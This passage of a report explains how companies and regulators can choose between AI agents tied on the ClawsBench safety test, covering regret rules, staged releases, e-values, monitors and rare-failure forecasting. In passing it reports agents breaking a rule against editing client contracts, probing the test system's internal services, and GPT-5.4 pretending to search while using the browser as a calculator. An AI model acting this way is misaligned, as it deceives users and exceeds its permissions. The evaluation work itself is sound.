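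A cautious company could instead give extra weight to harm that results from switching. Tetenov reports that counting such harm three times as heavily as harm from keeping the current model leads to a one-sided test at the 34% level, and that the usual 5% test makes sense only if the weight is 102. The one-sided p-value for GPT-5.4 having the lower rate is about 0.20, which is below 34%, so a company using Sonnet would switch if it applied a weight of three.

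### Taking the lowest measured rate

Tetenov cites Herbert Simon's 1945 argument that someone who must choose now should take the option the evidence favours, even by a small margin. Manski and Tetenov call this the empirical success rule and use regret to compare it with significance testing. For given true rates, regret is the probability of choosing wrongly multiplied by the loss from that choice.

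Their example is a trial with about 100 patients per group, in which the standard treatment has a true death rate of 25%. The table gives the chance of choosing the worse treatment and, in brackets, the regret in additional deaths per 100 patients.

| True death rate with the new drug | Use it only if significantly better | Use whichever did better in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3% (under 0.1) | 20.4% (1.0) |
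| 20% | 86.8% (4.3) | 21.2% (1.1) |
| 15% | 57.4% (5.7) | 4.2% (0.4) |
| 10% | 18.9% (2.8) | 0.3% (under 0.1) |

The significance rule almost never leads to adopting a worse drug, but it often leads to rejecting a much better one. The simpler rule leads to more mistakes when the new drug is slightly worse, but those mistakes do little harm.

The minimax regret criterion picks the rule whose largest regret, over all possible true rates, is smallest. With 100 patients per group, the largest regret is 7.1 points for the significance rule and 1.2 for the empirical success rule. With 50 per group it is 9.9 and 1.7, and with 30 it is 13.0 and 2.2. ClawsBench has about 41 effective trials per model, which falls between the last two sample sizes. These worst cases arise when the true rates are near 50% or above, where measurement error is large. For this pair of models, where the standard error is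 about 7.2 points, the largest regret is roughly 7.4 points for the significance rule and 1.2 for choosing the model with the lowest measured rate.

When two options have equal numbers of independent trials, choosing the one with the better result minimizes the maximum regret. Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, adds that an exact tie calls for a coin flip. In other designs, choosing the better result only approximates the rule that minimizes maximum regret, and Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, finds that the two rules can differ significantly in small samples.

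The advantage also holds with more options. Manski and Tetenov simulated trials of five treatments with 60 patients each. The largest regret was 12.5 points with a significance test corrected for multiple comparisons and 3.4 points with the empirical success rule, partly because the corrected test selects standard care whenever no alternative passes, even if standard care is only the third-best option.

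Judging a test by regret can also reduce the sample size it needs. *Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment* (2019), also by Manski and Tetenov, re-examines a melanoma trial that assigned about 970 patients to each of two treatments. The trial's designers had accepted a 17% chance of missing a difference of 5 percentage points, which amounts to a regret of 0.85 points (0.17 × 5). About 244 patients per treatment would have kept regret within that limit, even after allowing for a serious side effect of surgery.

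Choosing the model with the lowest unsafe rate is sensitive to luck. If two models have 12 and 13 unsafe trials out of 120, changing the outcomes of two trials could reverse the company-wide choice. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2022), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, criticise standard regret calculations on these grounds. These calculations consider only average regret, so a rule with a small average can still lead to large losses in some samples. Choosing by lowest rate also leaves out how useful the models are and how serious their failures are, unless the company includes those in the score.

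### Indifference zones

A tester who plans to choose the model with the lowest measured rate can make the test large enough for this rule to pick the best model reliably when the difference matters. In 1954 the statistician Robert Bechhofer proposed setting in advance the smallest difference worth caring about and the probability of picking the best option when its lead is at least that large. Smaller leads fall in the "indifference zone", where either choice is acceptable.

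For two models, the probability of a correct choice is Φ(d / SE), where d is the true gap, SE is the standard error of the difference, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For GPT-5.4 and Sonnet it works out as follows:

| True gap | Chance that the 24-task test picks the safer model | Tasks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 76% | 135 |
| 10 points | 92% | 34 |

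A conventional significance test would need about 390 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5 points. Bechhofer's approach needs fewer because it only has to choose the right model, not prove that the other is worse. Choosing among six equally precise models takes about 1.8 times as many tasks as choosing between two.

The approach gives no useful guarantee inside the indifference zone, so the company has to be willing to accept a gap of 4 points. With 2,000 relevant situations a month, that gap would mean 80 more unsafe actions each month.

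### Minimising expected harm

A company can estimate how likely each true rate is and choose the model with the lowest expected harm, instead of preparing for the worst case. This requires a prior, an estimate of how likely each rate was before the test. A flat prior treats all rates as equally likely.

With a flat prior and independent errors, the true gap between the two models is roughly normally distributed around the measured 6 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2. The chance that GPT-5.4 has the lower rate is Φ(6 / 7.2), or about 80%. If the models' results had a correlation of 0.5, that chance would be about 87%.

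When nothing else separates the models, an 80% chance that GPT-5.4 is safer is a good reason to choose it, but not to tell customers that it is safer. A company that made such statements at 80% confidence would be wrong one time in five. Manski similarly argues that when scientific evidence fits several hypotheses, a decision-maker can choose sensibly without accepting one and rejecting the others.

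The prior is the weak point of this method. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, call the approach compelling if the prior is credible, but note that its supporters have struggled to explain how to choose one. A flat prior also does not correct for the winner's curse. The stronger of the two earlier shrinkage adjustments reduces the gap from 6 points to about 2.3 and the chance that GPT-5.4 is safer to about two in three. The choice stays the same, but the reduction matters when other costs are considered.

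**Switching costs.** Suppose a company uses Sonnet in 24,000 relevant situations a year, an unsafe action costs it $100 on average, and switching would cost $100,000. With the flat prior, switching to GPT-5.4 would prevent about 1,440 unsafe actions a year, saving $144,000, so the company should switch. With the smaller gap, switching would prevent about 550, saving $55,000, so the company should stay with Sonnet. A company making its first purchase has no switching cost, so it would choose GPT-5.4 under either prior.

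**Severity.** Sonnet would have the lower expected harm if the average unsafe action by GPT-5.4 did more than 13/7 (about 1.9) times as much damage as one by Sonnet. There is a hint of such a difference in the task where a legal review forbids changes to client contracts. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 broke the rule in 2 of 10 trials on OpenClaw and Sonnet in none of 20. This is weak evidence (an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.10), but a law firm could reasonably act on it, since it would care about this task much more than most.

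**Lost work.** Manski and Tetenov suggest scoring each option by a weighted sum of its benefits and harms. If a safe completion adds 1 and an unsafe action subtracts h, GPT-5.4 scores 0.41 − 0.07h and Sonnet scores 0.48 − 0.13h. GPT-5.4 scores higher when h is above about 1.2, so an unsafe action must do somewhat more harm than a safe completion does good. That is probably true of most harms in the test, but not of an unwanted email label that takes a few seconds to remove. In the melanoma study, the weight on the side effect came from asking patients. A company could similarly ask the people who would have to deal with the assistant's mistakes.

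An average can hide rare disasters even when the weights are right. A company concerned mainly about its worst outcomes may prefer to compare a high quantile of harm, such as the damage exceeded in only 1% of weeks. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples when a quantile is the object of interest* (2026) studies minimax regret for quantiles instead of averages. However, a safety test with five trials of each task provides very little data about outcomes that rare.

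### Treating the tied models as equal

Another approach is to ignore the differences in measured rates within the tied set and choose on other grounds. It builds on subset selection, which the statistician Shanti Gupta developed in the 1950s and 1960s. Gupta's procedure keeps every option whose result is within a set distance of the best result. The distance is chosen so that the truly best option is kept with, say, 95% probability. For this pair the distance is about 12 points, so the procedure keeps both models.

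Subset selection does not choose among the models it keeps. The company can do that by comparing four further qualities.

**Usefulness.** Sonnet safely completed 7 percentage points more of its safety trials than GPT-5.4, but the interval for that difference runs from about −14 to 28 points. Sonnet also completed 56% of ordinary tasks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.4. Both differences are at least as uncertain as the difference in unsafe actions.

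Staff should read the failed trials and judge how much harm each failure would have caused. Li and colleagues describe a run on Claude Code in which Sonnet, asked to lock down sensitive files, also removed public access to a blog draft that was meant to be public. That is a nuisance, but altering five client contracts against legal advice could lead to a lawsuit.

Whether harm from a model can be reversed depends partly on the company's own systems, such as whether its software keeps old versions of edited contracts. If the company blocks outside email, it should leave out leaks by email when comparing the models, which may change their ranking.

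**Ease of oversight.** With full instructions on OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 averaged 8.6 tool calls per run and Sonnet 11.8, so a reviewer would have somewhat less to read for GPT-5.4. Across all OpenClaw runs, Sonnet made 377 direct calls to services inside the test system and GPT-5.4 made 25, although Sonnet was tested with twice as many sets of instructions. The order reversed on the developers' own harnesses, where Sonnet made no such calls on Claude Code and GPT-5.4 did most of its probing of these services on Codex. The company should therefore compare the models' calls on the harness it will use.

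The harness affects the other comparisons too. GPT-5.4 had an unsafe-action rate of 10% on Codex, and Sonnet had 13% on Claude Code. Both safely completed 50% of their trials. For a company that would use each model on its developer's harness, there is only about a 65% chance that GPT-5.4 has the lower unsafe-action rate, and neither model looks more useful on the safety tasks. The company could then reasonably choose between them based on severity and oversight.

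Treating tied models as equal stops a buyer from giving up real benefits for a safety advantage that may be due to chance, but it also throws away evidence. Under the flat prior, a company that chose Sonnet for its usefulness would have about an 80% chance of having picked the less safe model. That risk may be worthwhile if the safety gap is likely to be small and the failures are easy to repair. When failures are irreversible, the measured rate should still carry some weight.

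Having several criteria also makes it easy to justify almost any choice afterwards. A manager can cite Sonnet's completions or GPT-5.4's shorter logs to support whichever model they already prefer. Before testing, the company should rank the criteria and state how large a difference in each must be to count.

### When more evidence is worth buying

More testing is worth paying for only if it might change the decision. The following calculation assumes that the company will choose GPT-5.4 without more testing, and uses the same flat prior and invented costs as before.

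1. Find the most that any test could save. There is a 20% chance that GPT-5.4 is the less safe model, and in those cases it is worse by about 4 points on average. The expected loss from choosing it now is therefore about 0.8 points, or 0.8 additional unsafe actions per 100 situations. Perfect information would remove that loss.
2. Estimate how much of the loss a test of m new tasks would remove. The expected saving in points is s × [φ(u) − u × (1 − Φ(u))], where s = 7.2 × √(m / (24 + m)), u = 6 / s, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. For 24 new tasks, it is 0.30 points.
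3. Convert the saving to money. In 24,000 situations a year, 0.30 points is about 72 unsafe actions, worth $7,200.
4. Subtract the cost of the test. At the earlier prices of $100 per task and $4 per trial, five trials of each task on both models bring the cost to $140 per task, or about $3,400 in all.

| New tasks | Chance that the choice changes | Value | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8% | $3,400 | $1,700 | $1,700 |
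| 24 | 12% | $7,200 | $3,400 | $3,900 |
| 48 | 15% | $11,400 | $6,700 | $4,700 |
| 96 | 18% | $14,800 | $13,400 | $1,300 |
| 200 | 19% | $17,100 | $28,000 | −$10,900 |

The best test size is about 40 new tasks. If an unsafe action cost only $10, no test in the table would pay for itself, and the company should choose a model without further testing. A supplier whose customers together face a hundred times as many situations would gain a hundred times as much from the same test, so suppliers should normally test much more than individual buyers do.

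Even the best test for choosing between the models would probably find no significant difference, so it would not support a claim that the chosen model is safer. The company would stop at about 64 tasks, but an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 6 points takes about 270 in total. The test would still give the company a sounder basis for choosing.

The calculation assumes that the new tasks resemble the company's real work. If they do not, the company needs better data, as Manski puts it, and not just more. Stoye (2007) considers an extreme case in which the test represents only part of the work and the company knows nothing about how the models behave on the rest. Unless the test covers all the work, trials beyond some sample size do not reduce the largest regret. If the test covers half the work or less, even the first trial does not reduce that regret.

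Few buyers know that little about their own work, but the result is a good reason to check how well the tests cover that work before running more trials. A company whose staff mostly use Microsoft 365 would probably learn more from ten tasks in that software than from 40 more in an imitation of Gmail.

### Splitting the work between models

A company can split its work between the tied models. Manski has long argued for dividing people between treatments when the evidence does not show which is better, and calls this diversification. Splitting the work limits the harm from a wrong choice. It also produces data on both models in real use, especially if the company assigns the work at random.

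The next table gives the number of additional unsafe actions per month in 2,000 situations, compared with using only the safer model. It covers two cases, one where the true difference is at the lower end of its interval and one where it is at the upper end.

| Share of work given to GPT-5.4 | If Sonnet is safer by 8 points | If GPT-5.4 is safer by 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 160 | 0 |
| 70% | 112 | 120 |
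| 50% | 80 | 200 |
| 0% | 0 | 400 |

An even split has a larger worst case than giving everything to GPT-5.4, because the evidence favours GPT-5.4. Giving about 70% to GPT-5.4 and 30% to the other model has the smallest worst case, but with the flat prior it raises the expected unsafe-action rate from 7% to 8.8%.

This calculation favours a split, unlike the earlier minimax calculation, because it compares the losses that remain possible after seeing the result. The earlier one averaged each rule's losses over many repetitions of the test. Kitagawa and colleagues stay closer to the earlier approach but penalise large regrets more heavily, so the shares they assign reflect the strength of the evidence. With the flat prior, penalising squared regret would give GPT-5.4 about 94% of the work.

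Poor coverage pushes the shares towards an even split. If the tests represent a fraction p of the work, and p is at most one half, the minimax-regret share for the better-scoring model in Stoye's 2007 paper is

1/2 + (p / (2(1 − p))) × (measured gap).

With p at one half and a gap of 0.06, GPT-5.4 would get 53% of the work. But Stoye shows that a small enough gap in the tests' coverage makes no difference. By the paper's formula, with 41 independent trials per model, the company can give all the work to the better-scoring model if the tests represent at least about 88% of that work.

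The main objection to splitting is that some users get the worse model. Random assignment gives everyone the same chance of getting either model, but that does not help a client whose confidential file leaked through the one that turned out to be less safe. The objection is strongest when the people at risk are customers who never agreed to take part. A company can reduce the unfairness by rotating the models, so that each user spends time with both, or by giving each model different types of work. Dividing the work by type makes the models' records harder to compare, because the models would face different situations.

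Splitting the work can also increase the risk of a single disaster. Suppose each model has an independent 5% chance of a hidden flaw that would expose the whole customer database soon after deployment, even with limited use. A company using one model runs a 5% risk, and a company using both runs a risk of nearly 10%. Splitting is therefore better suited to frequent, minor harms that add up than to harms where one incident can ruin the company. It also requires two sets of instructions, permissions and monitoring, which a small company may not manage well. A company that mainly wants to learn more before committing can give the second model a small share of the work, provided both models are within the ceiling.

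## Releasing in stages and continuing the comparison in use

A limited release tests a model on users' real work, without the clues that let a model detect a test. The company gives the new model a small share of sessions, each of which is one user's run of the assistant on one job. The current model handles the rest, and the company increases the new model's share only if the results justify it. The unsafe-action rate in use is the share of sessions with an unsafe action. It is likely to be far lower than the rate on ClawsBench, whose tasks contain traps that are rare in ordinary work.

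OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited release of a model built to work alone for long periods. While a few staff were using it, the company saw unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed. It paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and added a monitor that follows each whole session and can pause it. It then replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards and restored limited access. OpenAI published no failure rates or thresholds for widening the release, so the case shows that a staged release can find failures but not how to use a staged release to compare two models.

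### Assigning sessions at random

A fair comparison requires both models to be in service at the same time. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several ChatGPT releases. The median variation within a single release was larger than the median change from one release to the next, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of that variation. A company that compared this month's model with last month's could therefore mistake a change in users' tasks for a change in safety. Assigning each session to one of the two models at random gives both the same mix of users and tasks on average.

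Software companies already release new versions this way. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) describes "canary tests", which randomly assign users to the current software or a release candidate and block the candidate if it performs significantly worse. According to *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022), such tests have caught bugs at Netflix and can stop a bad release automatically.

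The company should also check that each model received its planned share of sessions. If the plan was an even split and the log shows 52,000 sessions for one model and 48,000 for the other, chance is not a credible explanation. Crashed sessions may be missing from the log. If crashes tend to follow unsafe actions, the model that lost more sessions will look safer than it is.

Assigning models by session gives every user both models, so differences between users largely cancel. But one model may damage a shared folder that the other then has to use in the next session. Assigning each user to a single model reduces that problem but requires more data, as shown below.

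At first, the company should let both models take only actions that it can undo, such as drafting emails without sending them and editing files with saved versions. The log should include attempts that the software blocked, because a blocked attempt to send out a confidential file is evidence of the danger even though no harm was done. The company should then observe the models for a period after granting each new permission, since earlier sessions contain little evidence about how they will use it.

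### Harms that rule out a live trial

A live trial causes some of the harm it measures. Distinguishing a true unsafe-session rate of 0.10% from one of 0.15% takes about 78,000 independent sessions per model, and about 195 sessions across both models would be unsafe. That is 39 more than if the safer model had handled every session. If an unsafe session costs $100 to put right, the additional harm comes to $3,900, and the trial may be well worth running. If each unsafe session exposes a client's confidential file, the company should not run the trial.

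Before each stage, the company can multiply the planned number of sessions by the highest failure rate that its earlier evidence has not ruled out. If its tests rule out only leak rates above 0.1%, a stage of 5,000 sessions could produce five leaks. When even one would be unacceptable, the company has to withhold the relevant permission or have a person approve each action that would use it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of harm that a single run could cause, including deleting a production database and making an irreversible payment. Physical injury belongs in the same class, as does serious harm to people who never agreed to take part.

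Simulation can replace some of the missing evidence. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a test on coding agents inside OpenAI, in which a second model imitated the replies of the agents' tools. When that model had access to the original session, a matching copy of the code and a record of past replies, another model could pick out the real session only about half the time.

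### The number of sessions

The 78,000 comes from the sample-size formula used earlier for ClawsBench:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.0015 × 0.9985) / 0.0005².

A company with 2,000 relevant sessions a month would need six and a half years to collect that many for both models, while a supplier with a million a month could do it within a week.

Repeated sessions by the same user raise the figure, because some users' work is much riskier than others'. The effective sample size formula applies, with users in place of tasks. In the next table, each user stays with one model and has 20 sessions.

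| Correlation between a user's sessions | Sessions per model | Users per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78,000 | 3,900 |
| 0.01 | 93,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.05 | 153,000 | 7,600 |
| 0.10 | 227,000 | 11,400 |

A correlation of 0.10 is plausible. It would arise if every unsafe session came from the same 1% of users and one in ten of their sessions was unsafe, which gives an overall unsafe rate of 0.10%. Assigning models by session avoids most of this increase, because a risky user then raises both models' rates.

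### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

Nobody running a live trial will wait for 78,000 sessions before looking at the results, nor should they. But an ordinary 5% test allows for one look. If the team checks every week and stops at the first significant result, each check is another chance for luck to look like a difference. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the effect for two equally good treatments:

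| Planned looks | Chance of a false alarm if each look uses p < 0.05 | Threshold per look that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.029 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.011 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

If an evaluator checks an ordinary p-value indefinitely as data come in, a false alarm is eventually certain, even if the p-value is adjusted for clustering. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which nothing had any effect and checked cluster-adjusted p-values after every ten respondents. The false-alarm rate rose far above 5%.

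The thresholds in the last column solve the problem if the team fixes the number of looks in advance. Pocock applies them to a lymphoma trial with five planned looks. At the fifth look, 34% of patients had responded to one drug combination and 53% to the other, with a p-value of about 0.04. That would have been significant in a single test, but it was above the threshold of 0.016.

### E-values and confidence sequences

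A team that wants to check the results whenever it likes can use e-values. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains an e-value as the winnings of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the null is true. An e-process is an e-value that the analyst updates with each new observation. If the null is true, the chance that an e-process ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the team checks.

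Lindon and Malek show how to set up such a game for rare events. If half the sessions go to each model and the models are equally safe, the next unsafe session is equally likely to come from either. This holds even on busy or unusually risky days, as long as the risk rises by the same factor for both models.

Suppose the gambler suspects that the new model's rate is 1.5 times the current model's. In that case 60% of unsafe sessions should come from the new model. The gambler therefore multiplies the winnings by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, each time an unsafe session comes from the new model, and by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, each time one comes from the current model. If the coin is fair, the two multipliers average 1 and the winnings have no tendency to grow. Here is one invented run:

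| Unsafe sessions so far | From the new model | From the current model | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 3.4 |
| 30 | 22 | 8 | 9.3 |
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 25.5 |

By the fortieth unsafe session, the e-value has passed 20, and the company can conclude that the new model is less safe. If it assigned each user to one model, it should count only each user's first unsafe session, because unsafe sessions from the same user are not independent.

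If the true rates are 0.10% and 0.15%, this e-value takes about 60,000 sessions per model on average to reach 20. A single planned test with the same one-sided 5% error rate and 80% power needs about 62,000, though one in five e-value runs would need nearly 90,000. But if the new model is three times as unsafe as the current one, the e-value reaches 20 after about 9,500 sessions per model on average, and the company can stop the trial long before a fixed test would have ended.

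The matching intervals form a confidence sequence, which adds a new interval after every observation. With 95% probability, all of them contain the true value. After the 40 unsafe sessions in the table, Lindon and Malek's method with its simplest settings puts the new model's rate at between 1.05 and 11 times the current model's. An ordinary interval, valid for one planned look at the data, would run from 1.5 to 6 times. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial Adobe service that uses confidence sequences to compare versions of websites.

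### Rules for widening and withdrawing

The absence of an alarm is a poor reason to widen a release, for the same reason that a non-significant difference is poor evidence of equal safety. Widening requires a second e-value, which measures evidence against the hypothesis that the new model's rate of unsafe sessions is at least 1.5 times the current model's. Each unsafe session from the current model multiplies this e-value by 1.25, and each one from the new model multiplies it by 0.83. If both true rates are 0.10%, reaching an e-value of 20 takes about 75,000 sessions per model on average.

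A supplier's plan might look like this:

| Stage | Share for the new model | Permissions | Condition for widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Read files and draft replies | 1,000 sessions with no attempted grave action |
| 2 | 20% | Also edit files with saved versions | 10,000 sessions with the unsafe-action rate below a set ceiling |
| 3 | 50% | All planned permissions | The second e-value reaches 20 |

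At every stage, the supplier withdraws the new model if the first e-value reaches 20 or reviewers confirm a single grave action. The supplier can start reading transcripts when that e-value reaches 5, which has at most a 20% chance of ever happening if the models are equally safe.

A company with 2,000 sessions a month cannot follow the third rule, because it would need more than nine months to detect even a tripling of the rate by counting. A limited release mainly helps such a company find failures that its staff can recognise from one or two cases, and the company depends on its supplier's data for the rates.

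One named person, whose targets do not depend on the launch, should apply the rules and have the authority to switch the model off without calling a meeting. A deputy should cover absences. Pocock reports that 22 of 38 cancer trials in a survey had no stopping rule, and accepts that the final decision will always involve some judgement. It is sensible to let the named person withdraw a model earlier than the rules require, but never widen a release earlier than they allow. Pocock also advises some secrecy about interim results. Staff who hear that one model is doing badly may watch it more closely and report more of its mistakes.

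### How much data the new methods save

*Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, September 2026) applies e-processes to rankings of many models. In a simulation of six equally accurate models, with the ranking checked 200 times, ordinary rank intervals were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with 1.6% for the paper's method. Khosravi and Huo then replayed the results of 395 models on MMLU. Their method needed 6.2% of the full evaluation to determine whether each model belonged in the top three, because most models were far enough from the top that their testing could stop early. For the 20 highest-scoring models alone, it needed 31%. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, it had separated almost none of those 20 models by the halfway point.

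In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten models repeatedly on whole benchmarks. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, their method separated 41 of the 45 pairs after two complete runs, while the best competing method with the same guarantee needed six. Three closely matched models were still unresolved after 20 runs. Their simulations also show that methods that treat every item as independent can produce false winners when several items come from one conversation. They therefore treat each conversation as a single block of evidence, and a live trial should treat each user in much the same way.

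*CELEUS* (June 2026) reduces the number of answers that need checking. A small model predicts which of a larger model's answers are wrong, and the method checks the most informative answers more often, then corrects for the uneven selection. To get a 95% interval 5 percentage points wide on MMLU, it had to check 3,242 answers, compared with 8,144 for a simpler e-process method. Across three tests, it reduced checking by 54% to 62%. The same idea could reduce the number of transcripts that people read during a release, but an interval 5 percentage points wide is far too wide to measure a rate of 0.10%. *CELEUS* also draws from a fixed pool of questions, whereas live traffic keeps changing.

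All three papers measure the quality of answers, not unsafe actions, and the large savings come from comparing models that differ widely. Candidates that tied in a safety test are more like the three models that Gao and colleagues could not tell apart.

### Missed actions, changing users and updates

If a monitor catches only half the unsafe sessions, true rates of 0.10% and 0.15% appear as 0.05% and 0.075%. The trial then needs about 157,000 sessions per model, twice as many as if the monitor caught them all. False alarms also make the trial larger. If the monitor catches every unsafe session but wrongly flags one safe session in 1,000, the trial needs about 141,000 sessions per model, unless people read the flagged sessions and remove the false alarms.

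Measuring how much the monitor misses is hard. If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged sessions and find nothing wrong, the missed rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, which is more than either model's true rate. A better check is to feed the monitor recordings of known unsafe sessions from both models and count how many it flags. Some harm also takes weeks to surface, so the company should allow the same time for it to appear in both models' sessions before counting.

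Early users often differ from later ones. Volunteers may be more skilled, or may give the assistant stranger jobs. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair among these users, but the result may not hold for the rest of the company. A change of users can also create a false difference if the new model's share grows at the same time. In this invented example, the two models are equally safe at each stage:

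| | New model | Current model |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, volunteers | 10 of 10,000 (0.10%) | 90 of 90,000 (0.10%) |
| Stage 2, all staff | 150 of 50,000 (0.30%) | 150 of 50,000 (0.30%) |
| Both stages pooled | 160 of 60,000 (0.27%) | 240 of 140,000 (0.17%) |

The pooled figures make the new model look more than 50% worse because most of its sessions came from the riskier stage. The analyst should compare the models within each stage and then combine the differences. An e-value has to use the odds that applied at the time of each session. In stage 1, if the two models are equally safe, only one unsafe session in ten would come from the new model on average.

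Similarly, if the supplier updates the new model halfway through the trial, the earlier sessions are evidence only about the old version. The company should ask for fixed versions and apply any change to the harness or instructions to both models at the same time. An urgent security fix cannot wait for the trial to end, so the company should specify in the plan which changes restart the count.

### Failures too rare for a limited release

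Some failures are too rare to appear in any affordable trial but will still happen once millions of people use the model. Researchers have begun to estimate the rates of such failures from much smaller tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each of several hundred requests is to produce a harmful output, including requests that produced none when tried once. They fit a curve to the ten riskiest requests and extend it to predict how risky the worst request among tens of thousands would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones.

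Importance sampling estimates the chance that a model gives a harmful output to one particular request. The tester alters a copy of the model so that it often produces harmful outputs, samples from the copy, and weights each output by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. For example, if one in ten outputs from the altered model is harmful, and each of those is 1,000 times less likely from the original, the original's rate is one in 10,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports estimating rates of about that size from 500 samples. At a rate of one in 10,000, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful output 95% of the time.

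Yang and colleagues estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling in the settings that were easiest to verify. But the models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and estimates from 128 samples could still be wrong by a factor of about 16. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not an altered one, and repeatedly shift sampling effort towards partial outputs that seem to be leading to the rare event.

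OpenAI now includes simulated deployment in its safety review before a release, and afterwards it can compare the forecasts with what happened. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that where a misbehaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often the model would use the browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which it put at 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations when the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers can reduce. Simulation also misses very rare failures, since one that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The researchers suggest sampling more of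 the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias. This may still miss failures that arise only when a new model can do things that the old conversations didn't involve.

Forecasts that can be wrong by a factor of ten or more cannot rank two tied models, but they can help a company decide which permissions to withhold. If the forecast for an irreversible action is one in a million sessions, the true rate could well be one in 100,000. A supplier with ten million sessions a month should therefore plan for 100 cases instead of ten.

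## What regulators and auditors can require

A company that cannot tell two models apart can choose its own rule for deciding between them, but a regulator must decide in advance what an inconclusive test means for every company. That default determines the outcome whenever the evidence is weak. Suppose a supplier wants to replace GPT-5.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its office assistant. On the ClawsBench results, the unsafe-action rate could fall by 8 percentage points or rise by 20. With the same data, the supplier cannot make the change if it must show that the rate will rise by less than 2 points, but the regulator cannot stop the change if it must show that the rate will rise.

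### Who should bear the cost of an inconclusive result

The best reason to put the burden of proof on the developer is that it controls the evidence. It decides how many tasks to write, how often to run them and when to stop, and it has the model before anyone else does. If an inconclusive result counts in its favour, it gains by testing less. Much of the harm from a bad model also falls on people who had no say in the release, and some of it is permanent. Tetenov argues that a strict test for drug approval discourages companies from submitting products they privately know to be bad, and the same argument applies here.

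The case for making the regulator show that a model is dangerous is that developers cannot always prove it is safe. Kaur showed that no practical amount of testing can rule out the rarest harms, so demanding such proof amounts to a ban. This demand also favours models already in service, which may never have passed the same test, and blocking a new model causes harm if it is safer than they are. A large test costs a small developer as much as a big one, so a heavy burden of proof also protects the biggest companies from competition.

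Which argument should win depends on what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. A developer that asks for an exemption from a safety duty should then be refused, because refusal only requires it to do what other developers do. A regulator that orders the withdrawal of a model already used by millions of people should have to produce some evidence of danger, though not necessarily evidence that is statistically significant at the 5% level. If the harm is irreversible, a warning that meets a lower standard of evidence is enough to justify restricting the permission that makes the harm possible.

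Whether the developer has to prove that a model is safe or the regulator has to prove that it is unsafe, the developer should have to supply an adequate test, since often nobody else can. A minimum test size matters most when the regulator has to prove the case, because a test too small to find anything then practically guarantees that the model stays in use.

European rules put most of the burden on the developer. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and these companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) allows a company that signs it to release a model only after the company itself determines that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. These are large-scale dangers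 such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. The determination must include a safety margin for uncertainty, and the company must justify it in a report to the EU's AI Office, which checks compliance.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The Code relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model can qualify for one risk and not for another. The reference model must have reached the market before the chapter was published or have gone through the full risk assessment. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

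The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
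3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect such an increase.

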